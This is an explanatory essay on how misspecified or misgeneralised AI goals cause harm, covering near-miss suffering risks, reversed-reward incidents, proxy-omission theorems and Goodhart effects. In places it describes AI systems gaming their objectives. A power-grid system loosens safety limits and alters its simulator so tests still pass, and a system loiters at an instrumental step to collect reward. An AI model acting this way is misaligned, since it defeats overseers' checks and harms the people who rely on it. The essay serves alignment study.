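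Carlsmith replies that nobody has adequately defended the assumption that attacking would be so much easier than defending. He thinks that if the assumption is true, people could ask corrigible superintelligences to help, perhaps by enforcing minimal restrictions. This would work only if the corrigible systems existed before an unrestrained one became too powerful to stop.

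## The view that a near miss could be worse than a wide miss

Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, argues in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI system whose goal is nearly right about people might cause far more suffering than one with no interest in people at all. He is questioning the assumption behind the views so far that a learned goal closer to the intended one is no worse than a more distant one.

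His argument depends on some possible futures being worse than extinction. If extinction counts as 0, a universe full of paperclips is worth about 0 too, and value fragility implies that a slightly wrong goal leads to a future worth little more. But a future can be worth less than 0 if it contains enormous numbers of beings who would be better off not existing. A system that wants only paperclips has no reason to create minds for their own sake, whether happy or miserable, but a system that values minds does, and it might get something wrong about them.

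### Two ways for a good goal to turn harmful

In Tomasik's first example, developers give a system a function V that perfectly scores every possible future by human standards, and they tell it to maximize V. A cosmic ray then hits the computer's memory and reverses the sign, so the system maximizes −V. V gives torture a very low score, so −V gives it a very high one. The developers' accuracy makes the result worse, because a system with a cruder version of V would target the outcomes people most want to avoid less precisely.

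Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, and separate teams could each specify the function to catch human slips. But people do make such slips. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked the IT staff whether a security warning sent to the campaign chairman, John Podesta, was real. A staff member replied that it was "a legitimate email", and hackers got into Podesta's account. The staff member later said he had meant to type "illegitimate", so a small typo did harm that a reply of random letters would not have done.

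The second example is perhaps slightly more realistic. People ask a system to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The system correctly understands that it should create a great many minds, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off. It builds creatures whose brains are a little abnormal, and they live with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

The only error here is in the concept of happiness, but the rest of the goal multiplies its effect by the number of lives. Suppose each life is worth 1 if the system has the right concept and −1 if it has the wrong one. With the wrong concept, a million lives total minus one million, whereas a system that did nothing would score 0. Still, Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than in the first example, because this system isn't trying to cause any.

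Tomasik finds a similar pattern in an old Buddhist custom of freeing captured animals. The custom is now partly a business in which hunters trap birds for people to buy and release, then often trap the same birds again. This business exists only because people care about animals. He presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he thinks this might not hold for a powerful AI system.

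### Suffering as a by-product

Systems with no interest in minds might still create some, which complicates the comparison between a near miss and a wide miss. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) explains how this could happen. A superintelligence with almost any goal could want robot workers and scientists, some of which might be able to suffer. It might also try to learn what alien species are likely to want by simulating the evolution of life in enough detail to create sentient animals. It would have no reason to avoid the suffering, even though it wouldn't value it.

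Gloor suggests that a system with easily satisfied goals could be worse in this respect. A paperclip maximizer would give up some paperclips for every simulation it ran. A system whose only goal was to protect a single paperclip would have no competing use for its spare resources, so it might run many more simulations. Easily satisfied goals may make a system less likely to seize power, but they could make the result worse if it did so anyway.

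Tomasik adds that a near miss might involve less suffering than a wide miss. The system that built unhappy minds by mistake might still follow human values closely enough to avoid creating the worst agony, such as that of animals being eaten alive. A near miss might not be worse than full success either, because many near-miss systems might have such a mistaken concept of sentience that they would create far fewer sentient beings than a fully aligned system, and perhaps less suffering. He doesn't claim to know whether near misses or wide misses are more dangerous overall, though he suspects that something like the flipped sign could be bad enough to make near misses more dangerous, even if it were very unlikely.

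### The curve

Tomasik compares the risk from near misses to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no tax revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between. If nobody did alignment research, there would be almost no risk of a near miss, because nobody would have aimed at human values. If the research succeeded perfectly, there would be no near miss. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so further research could raise or lower it, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

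This curve shows only the suffering from near misses. To find the total, we have to add the suffering that indifferent systems would cause. As a toy model, let p be progress in alignment, from 0 to 1. Say the chance of a wide miss is $(1-p)^2$, the chance of a near miss is $2p(1-p)$, and the chance of full success is $p^2$. If a wide miss causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss causes n units and success causes none, then the expected suffering is

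$$S(p)=(1-p)^2+2np(1-p).$$

With n = 2, expected suffering rises from 1 at p = 0 to about 1.33 at p = 1/3, and doesn't fall back to 1 until p = 2/3. With n = 0.5, expected suffering equals 1 − p, so it falls from the start. The chance of a near miss rises and then falls in the same way in both cases. In this model, partial progress increases total suffering only if near misses are worse than wide misses on average.

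There is good reason to doubt that near misses are worse. Most small errors would deprive us of something good without creating anything terrible. A system that gave too little weight to variety might give people dull lives, but these could still be pleasant. Gloor's later essay, *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, estimates that the vast majority of flawed outcomes would contain no more suffering than a typical outcome with unaligned AI, although the worst could contain more.

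The average therefore depends on how common the worst cases are and how bad they would be. If an ordinary near miss causes 0.5 units of suffering and a disaster causes 10,000, the average is about 10.5 when one near miss in a thousand is a disaster, and about 0.51 when one in a million is. Partial progress makes things worse at the first rate and better at the second. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such disasters would happen or how much suffering they would cause.

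It is also unclear where on the curve AI development would start. One AI safety researcher argued that developers would never be at the far left, because they all want systems that do what they're asked, and fairly obvious methods will produce roughly the right kind of goal. He pictured a dartboard with a wonderful bullseye and some terrible areas around it. A dart that misses the board scores nothing, so learning to hit the board could be harmful, but if the darts will hit it anyway, better aim is an improvement.

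Another participant wasn't convinced, arguing that even close to the target, a small improvement could make a system more interested in creating sentient beings, and more of them would then suffer if something else went wrong. The researcher's starting point seems reasonable for systems built on language models, given their early grasp of human concepts. Someone who thinks training produces goals as strange as a taste for meaningless word fragments would put the starting point much further from the target, where Tomasik's worry is stronger.

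### When happiness counts as well

*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* classifies moral views by what they recommend in practice. Downside-focused views mainly recommend preventing bad things such as suffering. Upside-focused views put great weight on achieving a very good future, usually one with vast numbers of happy beings. On many upside-focused views, a future in which 99% of people flourish and 1% live in constant misery is close to the best possible. On a strongly downside-focused view, it is worse than today's world, because the 1% would be an enormous number of people.

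The toy model can include this difference. Suppose full success also creates happiness worth 10 units, and keep n at 2. Someone who subtracts suffering from happiness will find that progress has made things worse only until p reaches about 0.15, while someone who counts only suffering will find that it has done so until p reaches two thirds. They agree about every probability, but only the first counts the happiness from success, which makes up for the risk.

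Tomasik illustrates the asymmetry with a rough calculation. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. A system that successfully opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while a system with a flipped sign would produce the maximum. If the chance of a flipped sign is more than one in a million, giving the system this goal does more harm than good on average. A person who wants more of something rare, such as happiness or paperclips, has much less to fear from a reversal, because there is little of it to lose.

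Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and says he is undecided about whether the consideration makes concern for suffering harmful overall. The calculation also leaves out any suffering that the system might prevent other powerful agents from causing.

Weighing suffering heavily doesn't always make the aligned goal more dangerous. A classical utilitarian, who counts both happiness and suffering, might ask a system to fill the universe with happy minds and get unhappy ones by mistake, whereas a negative utilitarian wouldn't make that request. If the sign of the goal flips, the outcome is equally bad under both views, because they agree about which future is worst.

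Gloor's main concern is suffering, but he still views alignment research fairly favourably. He thinks the trade is probably worthwhile for people who care about happiness and suffering to a similar degree, and less clearly so for people with downside-focused views. Even on downside-focused views, he expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. A system that cared about suffering would, after all, avoid creating miserable workers and simulations.

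### Keeping a goal far from its opposite

Developers can teach a system some human values without teaching it all of them. Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), proposes designing systems so that no simple error could lead to a fate worse than death. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe filling with paperclips. A system that maximizes human values, V, fails his test because flipping one sign would make it maximize −V. Other agents could also threaten such a system, since they can see what it would most try to prevent.

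Yudkowsky thinks that adding a decoy to the goal would not fix this problem. With a decoy, developers would tell the system that the worst possible event is for someone to write a certain meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. If the sign flipped, the system would fill the universe with those pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But Yudkowsky expects the system to infer that the only likely cause of so many papers is the decoy itself, which would give it a reason to leave the decoy out when it built its successor.

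He prefers that early systems never contain a full description of human values, especially the parts that distinguish death from worse things. Such a system could have a limited task and avoid large effects on the world unless its operators had approved them. It would then avoid terrible effects without needing a description of them. If it learned from examples, the people labelling them could mark both death and anything worse as "bad". Flipping the sign of its goal could still kill everyone, but the goal wouldn't contain the information needed to pick out anything worse.

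Yudkowsky doesn't think developers can keep a system as far from causing extinction as from causing fates worse than death, because any system powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it. Those fates are a much narrower target because they require a system that specifically seeks out, or at least identifies, a very bad region of possible futures.

This is a strong reply to the flipped sign, and a system with a limited task wouldn't try to fill the universe with minds. But this approach conflicts with the hope that an AI system will be safe because it has learned human values in full. It is also harder to apply to language models, which already know what people consider cruel. Developers who train such a model to avoid cruelty are giving it a goal that refers to cruelty.

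Gloor suggests giving a system a second, simpler goal as a backup in case prevention fails. This goal would take over if the first didn't pass certain safety checks. It's difficult to choose checks that people with different values can accept and to make sure they trigger at the right time.

### Reversed preferences in real systems

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a real case of a flipped sign. A bug at OpenAI reversed the reward while researchers were training a language model to write text people liked. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty for straying too far from natural language, so the model wrote fluently but was trained to get low ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent. The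 researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

In this case, accurate feedback about what people disliked trained the model to write it, as Tomasik's argument predicts. But the reward was wrong, and the model learned it correctly, so this wasn't goal misgeneralization. The harm was slight because the model could only produce text and the researchers could discard it.

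One AI safety researcher later estimated a chance of under one in a million that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed. He thought such a system would probably fail to learn anything. He found the danger more plausible if someone gave a reversed goal to an already very capable system, but he doubted that developers would build AI that way. Language models fall somewhere between these cases. They already know a great deal when developers start to shape their behaviour, but that training is gradual enough for people to check on it.

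A more recent experiment reversed preferences on purpose. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a reward model, the kind of model that scores a language model's answers during training. They used 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as the better one. Before this training, the model preferred the harmful answer in none of 799 test pairs of advice. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from seven other areas, including law, careers and home safety. Training on financial advice instead raised the figure to 97%. After the same amount of training to prefer politer medical answers, the model still chose sound advice about 90% of the time.

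The altered models still did well on a standard test of reward models, losing only about 5 points out of 84, so a developer looking at the overall score might have missed the problem. But their preference for harm was much weaker than the original preference for sound advice. It also carried over poorly to broad, open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Across eight of these questions, the medical version preferred the harmful answer 17% of the time and the financial version 37%, compared with 0.5% for the original model. Puri and Prakash had also deliberately reversed every label in the training data, a much larger change than one wrong symbol.

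Neither case resembles Tomasik's second example, in which a system creates minds and is slightly wrong about what makes them happy. Nobody has documented an AI system doing anything like this, and his closest cases, such as the trade in captured birds, involve the actions of people rather than AI systems.

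## What is lost when a goal leaves out part of what was wanted

Yudkowsky's essay on fragile value describes minds that each lack one whole part of human values, such as boredom. Grace expects a trained system to have every part but get many of them slightly wrong. Theorems about both kinds of error show how much value can be lost to each when a system pursues its goal as far as it can.

The best-known theorems about wrong goals concern goals that leave something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) imagine someone who wants a powerful robot to improve the world but can tell it about only some of the things that matter. The results apply equally to a robot that learned an incomplete goal in training.

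### Omitted attributes fall to their floors

In this model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. True utility, U, rises with every attribute. The robot maximizes a proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores the others. A cost function, C, also rises with every attribute, and the robot can reach only states where C is at most 0. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

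Theorem 1 shows that when a robot maximizes its proxy and settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the robot's score, so it would not yet have reached the maximum. The robot makes this trade even if people value the omitted attribute highly and the proxy gains very little.

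That need not be a disaster, because the floor might be acceptable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. For every utility level u, the feasible states (ignoring the floors) with utility of at least u must form a compact set, which here means a set that includes its own boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. In other words, if we change the world far enough in any direction, it either becomes infeasible or has utility below u. If this condition holds and some omitted attribute has a low enough floor, maximizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or below, however low u is.

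In the proof, a disaster is any state with utility below u. A continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set, so one of the feasible states that aren't disasters has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score, provided that the omitted attribute is above its minimum. The new state scores higher than every state that isn't a disaster, so it must be a disaster. A robot whose score keeps approaching the maximum will eventually score higher than every state that isn't a disaster and stay there, so every state it reaches from then on is a disaster.

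Omission can be harmless when the compactness condition fails. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, where x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the robot's goal includes only y. If x can fall to −100, the robot raises y to 105, and true utility reaches 110. Each unit of x that the robot gives up allows one more unit of y, which people always value twice as much.

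The theorem applies when such trades eventually turn bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as, roughly, how much utility people gain from putting slightly more resources into it. Under some technical assumptions, the compactness condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows. The robot then takes resources from something increasingly scarce to add to something people already have plenty of.

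### Omission compared with a wrong weight

A small example, which isn't in the paper, shows how leaving an attribute out differs from giving it too little weight. Let true utility be U = a + b, with the constraint $e^a + e^b \le 2$. We can treat this as 2 units of a resource, of which a uses $e^a$ and b uses $e^b$. U is highest when each uses 1 unit, so a and b are both 0 and U is 0.

A robot that sees only a lets b fall to its floor. If the floor is −5, b costs just 0.007, and the other 1.993 buys an a of 0.69, so U is about −4.3. Another robot sees both attributes but maximizes a + wb, where w should be 1. It spends w times as much on b as on a, which gives

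$$U=\ln\frac{4w}{(1+w)^2}.$$

| What the robot maximizes | Floor on b | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | −10 | 0 |
| a + 0.5b | −10 | −0.12 |
| a + 0.1b | −10 | −1.1 |
| a + 0.01b | −10 | −3.2 |
| a | −1 | −0.5 |
| a | −5 | −4.3 |
| a | −10 | −9.3 |

Halving the weight of b lowers U very little. Even at a hundredth of the right weight, the robot stops cutting b at about −3.9, because further cuts would save too little money to be worthwhile. A robot that omits b has no reason to stop before the floor. But there is no sharp line between underweighting b and omitting it. For small weights, each tenfold reduction lowers U by about another 2.3, and a robot that gives b about one 44,000th of the right weight does as much damage as one that omits b when the floor is −10.

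*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about errors of this kind. It defines a tradeoff proxy as one that rises with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. Maximizing such a proxy always leads to the frontier, where no attribute can be increased without reducing another. But if the attainable levels of the attributes are bounded, every state on the frontier is the single best state for some tradeoff proxy, so the worst such proxy leads to the frontier state that people like least.

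Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a system that runs a restaurant and whose goal covers both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under one possible tradeoff proxy, the system would buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as it could, and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

The weight doesn't have to be extreme for this to happen. In the example with a and b, call the amounts spent on them x and y. Since a + b is the logarithm of xy, people want to spend something on both. Suppose a robot maximizes x + 0.99y instead. This goal gives y nearly the right weight but makes spending on one attribute a substitute for spending on the other. Money always scores slightly better when spent on a, so b falls to its floor, as if the robot's goal had omitted it. A robot that maximizes a + 0.99b has the same 1% error in its weight and loses almost nothing. Wrong weights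 are therefore much safer when the learned goal also captures the diminishing value of getting more of each thing.

A goal can also contain something extra. For example, a reward might be correct except that it also gives a little for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even this slight error can cause severe misalignment. Suppose reaching the real goal gives a reward of 1,000, but the system then has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so it averages roughly 1 per step. If the faulty reward gives 50 for every step spent at the preparatory stage, the system will stay there and never finish the job.

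### When the loss has a limit

The outcome in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main illustration is much less bad than Theorem 2 might suggest. A website recommends content, and its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is extremely hard.

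When designers want the largest total of four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the proxy counts only two attributes, weighted equally, and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 of each of those two and none of the others. The total is then 14.1, so the designers lose about 30% of what they could have had. Even if attributes could be negative, the total couldn't fall below −20, because the limit on the sum of squares also limits how far each attribute can fall.

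Whether 14.1 is an improvement depends on the starting point. A site that began with 3 of everything, for a total of 12, would gain, but one that began with 3 each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18, would lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the second case, since they assume that diversity and well-being start high. In their simulation, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

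Neth makes the same point about Theorem 2 in general. The theorem shows that maximizing the proxy would be very harmful if the floors were low enough, but real floors might not be that low. He also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. If that value is −1, for example, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least −1 includes every feasible state, and this set isn't compact because attributes can fall without limit.

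This is a serious gap, because people who worry about value fragility usually expect a future of little worth, not an infinitely bad one. But omitting part of what was wanted can still lose nearly all the value when utility is bounded. In the example with a and b, we can score each outcome by $e^U$ instead of U. This ranks the outcomes in the same order, but the best now scores 1 and nothing scores below 0. The robots behave as they did before, but Theorem 2 no longer applies. With a floor of −10, the robot that omits b scores about 0.0001, while the one that gives b half its proper weight scores 0.89.

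The score $e^U$ equals xy, the product of the amounts spent on the two attributes. If people cared about the sum x + y instead, the robot that ignored b would do them no harm, since every way of spending the whole budget would be equally good. As with Yudkowsky's missing components, the damage depends on whether more of one thing can make up for less of another.

Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible world with that attribute at its floor would be worse than the present one. Theorem 1 then implies that a robot that fully maximizes the proxy leaves people worse off than when it started. The result also holds on bounded scales, but the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Someone has to judge that no improvement in the other attributes could make up for the loss,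 which is plausible for consciousness but not for most hobbies.

Neither approach shows how soon the harm would occur. A robot with little power might spend years making trades that help people and never reach the harmful ones.

### Freezing, updating and stopping

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to prevent the robot from changing the omitted attributes. If its proxy values the remaining attributes as people would with the omitted ones held fixed, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But the robot then has to preserve things that nobody has been able to list for it. Researchers have tried to solve this by penalizing large changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

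The other remedy is to give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals. Regular updates alone guarantee nothing, because the robot could destroy an omitted attribute between two updates for a tiny gain in the proxy. In the worst case, people do best by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it wastes nothing and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise the proxy. People can then put the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy and change it when others become more important.

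Suppose people in the earlier example spend 1.5 on a and 0.5 on b, so U is about −0.29. Extra money would help them more if spent on b, so they tell the robot to maximize b alone. It moves money from a to b, and U rises until it reaches 0, with 1 spent on each. If they change the proxy then, they have reached the best possible state with a robot whose goal never included more than half of what they wanted. If they wait until only 0.1 is left on a, U is about −1.7, much worse than at the start. The robot must therefore change the world slowly enough for people to react, which is a more precise version of Grace's concern about how fast people can correct AI systems.

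With more attributes, combining the remedies works best. At each update, people put the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity in the proxy and freeze the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this eventually leads to the best possible state, under standard assumptions about diminishing returns and rising costs. Neth replies that people would have to know the sensitivity of every attribute to do this, but they use proxies because they can't measure everything.

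Neth considers a more modest approach, in which people run the system until things start to get worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether life is improving overall, without measuring every attribute. Even that can be hard, because harm may appear late or have some other cause. Neth's approach also depends on corrigibility, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's updates do, because the system has to let people switch it off.

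### Errors in a few rare states

A goal can also be almost exactly right in nearly every state and badly wrong in a few. Cross and colleagues examine whether a strict test at the end of training could rule this out. They treat states of the world as points in an n-dimensional cube. Human value f and the system's value g are continuous functions on the cube, and each takes every value from 0 to 1. The system passes the test if, when we draw states from a fixed distribution, f and g rarely differ by much:

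$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x)-f(x)|>\alpha\,\big]<\beta.$$

Cross and colleagues use the term "C-proxy" for a function that passes. They prove that for any positive α and β, however small, some C-proxy is catastrophic for every possible f. They call a C-proxy catastrophic if expected human value falls to its minimum as the system's power to optimize grows without limit.

The proof constructs such a function. We start with f and trim its highest and lowest values by less than α, so that no state scores quite 1. Then we add a narrow spike that reaches 1 at the state people like least, and another that drops to 0 at some other state to keep the function's range complete. The system now ranks the worst state for people highest. We can make the spikes narrow enough that the probability of sampling either one is below β. If the world is a line from 0 to 1, we sample it evenly and β is 0.001, two spikes that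 are each 0.0004 wide meet this condition, because they cover 0.0008 of the line in total.

This doesn't contradict the earlier 2ε guarantee, which requires the two functions to be close on every reachable outcome, whereas a C-proxy may be completely wrong on a few outcomes. Random tests will probably miss those few, but a strong enough optimizer will find them, as in the search for the highest-scoring face.

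Cross and colleagues also give a version for worlds with a limited number of states. A system controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible settings. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. The system's ratings match people's for the first three settings, but it rates the crash 1. Developers could check all four settings, but 20 switches would have over a million, and a single error in rating them could be enough to lead the system to cause a crash.

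The test can be looser if people consider some states perfect. In a world of 1,000 states, 50 of them perfect, a catastrophic goal has to be wrong about at least 51, assuming people's ratings take at least three different values. But Cross and colleagues call a goal catastrophic only if every way of optimizing it leads to the worst result, so a system with just one error might still rate a crash as highly as the perfect states and happen to choose it.

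These theorems prove that disastrous goals could pass the test, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues call their spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to suit people well. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each function. Training may favour simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. They point out that the choice of language can make the probability of any particular function almost as high or as low as one likes.

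### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much a goal would have to contain to be safe to give a very capable system. They consider fixed goals that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. They compare an untrained robot, which would probably fall over and lie there, with a superintelligent robot that might rearrange the whole world to achieve a randomly chosen goal. They count a result as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set somewhere between these two outcomes.

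They prove a lower bound on the number of bits that the system's goal, $\hat r$, must contain about the true one, $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{d}{p}.$$

In typical cases, d grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The other quantity, p, is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Dividing by p accounts for safe outcomes that the system can't reach. If it can reach only one in a million, the goal has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes.

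Marklund and colleagues apply this to an AI system that maintains the software for a power grid. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, because an outcome includes everything the system will observe, and that the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. If the system's goal is to have few outages and pass simulated tests, it might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Developers could forbid this once they noticed it, but they couldn't list every failure in advance.

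The size of this estimate depends on a strong assumption. The basic theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others, so a system that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes form known groups and everything in a group has the same value, and they argue that the number of groups needed would still be enormous. But this version assumes that what the system learns about one group never applies to another. People learn much more efficiently than that, and language models seem to as well, so the real requirement could be far smaller.

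Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: under mild conditions, even a tiny amount of information can be useful if the system doesn't optimize too hard. For some proxy and some limited amount of optimization pressure, people do better than they would with the best untrained system. The law doesn't show how much better they would do, or how developers could find the right amount of pressure.

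### Whether learned goals omit or misweight

Omissions are most likely when nobody can measure what matters. The recommender's designers left out community well-being for that reason, and human raters can't reward a quality they can't see in an answer. Language models may be less prone to complete omissions, because pretraining gives them concepts for most of what people care about. Their sycophancy looks more like too much weight on pleasing the user and too little on telling the truth. But a system can have a concept of something without having it as part of its goal, and a weight can be so small that it hardly differs from an omission.

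Correct feedback may not reveal the omission either. If b never changes in training, the feedback fits any weight on b, including zero, much as it fitted both the cheese and the corner for the simulated mouse. The omission may also go undetected when b does change. Suppose a robot is too weak during training to push b below −0.1. A robot that omits b and one that gives it half its proper weight would both cut it to −0.1, so they would behave identically, and U would be only about 0.009 below the best possible. That shortfall is within the 0.02 tolerance used in the mouse example, so training could stop at either robot. If the robots later become powerful enough to push b to −10, the one with half the proper weight loses 0.12 and the one that omits b loses 9.3.

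## What is lost when a goal tracks the intended one imperfectly

A learned goal can cover everything people care about and still assign inaccurate values to outcomes. The resulting loss depends on how large the rare errors get and whether the largest ones fall on bad outcomes.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal:

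- Regressional: picking the highest scores also picks whatever noise raised them.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds.
- Causal: someone's intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything.
- Adversarial: another agent exploits the proxy, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

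The regressional effect is mild on its own. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An option that scores 6 points above average then has an expected true value 3 points above average. The score overstates the option's value, but a higher score still indicates a better option on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest Goodhart effect to overcome, because Bayesian statistics shows how far to discount each score. It considers the extremal effect harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as a system grows more powerful.

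### Light and heavy tails

The regressional effect is no longer mild when errors can be enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The error has a light tail if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks at least exponentially as x grows, and a heavy tail if that probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns, for example, have heavy tails.

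Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, the true value has no upper limit, and we keep only the options that score above some threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the remaining options grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, that average returns to what it was without selection, even though the score keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

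For example, a system might score some plans and carry out the highest-scoring one. The plans' true values are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In the light-tailed case, the errors in the scores have the same distribution. In the heavy-tailed case, the score is exactly right for 999 plans in 1,000, but a fault adds thousands of points to the other one's score. The amount added varies widely and is unrelated to the plan's true value.

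| Plans examined | Average true value of the chosen plan, light-tailed errors | The same, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

When the system chooses among 100 plans or fewer, the score with rare faults is the better guide because it is nearly always exactly right. Among 10,000 plans, at least one almost certainly has a faulty score, and the system chooses the plan whose score has the biggest fault, even though that plan is no better than average.

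"Catastrophic" here means losing all the gain over an average option. When errors are independent of true value, a higher true value can only help an option pass the threshold, so the options that pass are, as a group, at least as good as average. How bad an average option is depends on where the options come from. An average plan from a list of things people normally do is harmless. But Carlsmith's argument about the tails is about a system that chooses among all possible arrangements of matter, and an average one of those is worthless.

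Other researchers distinguish more outcomes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. When the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the effect is strong, and higher scores go with lower true value among the top scorers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a case where the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimization stays useful. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others, the true value has a heavy tail, which, surprisingly, makes it easier for a noisy measure to find something excellent.

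### Why staying close to the starting model may not help

Developers who train a language model against a learned reward usually penalize it for moving away from the model they started with. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for new behaviour P and starting behaviour Q is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Choosing the best of n answers moves the behaviour by $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ nats, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

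Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score has a heavy tail under the starting model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Suppose the starting model's answers score above x with probability $1/x^3$, so that one answer in $10^{18}$ scores above a million. A policy that gives such an answer once in every 100,000 answers raises the average score by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0003 nats. Otherwise it answers as the starting model does, so its true value hardly changes. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would take a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

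The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalty would more likely let both the score and the divergence grow, which could still improve the true value. They are more pessimistic about training that caps the divergence at a fixed level, because the most effective way to raise the score within the cap could be to make the rare faults more severe.

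### The angle between two rewards

A proxy can also be slightly wrong about everything instead of badly wrong about a few things. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. A reward function therefore acts as a direction in the space of policies, and training pushes the policy as far as it can go in that direction.

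Karwowski and colleagues measure how different two rewards are by the angle between their directions, after removing any differences that can't affect how the rewards rank policies. The angle is 0 exactly when both rewards put all policies in the same order.

In a toy example, the available policies fill a triangle on a map, with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 6), and the true reward is x, the distance east. Training starts at (0, 0) with the proxy x + y, which points 45° away from the true reward. The policy moves north-east until it reaches the triangle's longest side at (2, 2), where the true reward is 2. Moving north-west along that side still increases x + y, so the policy ends at (0, 6), where the true reward is 0.

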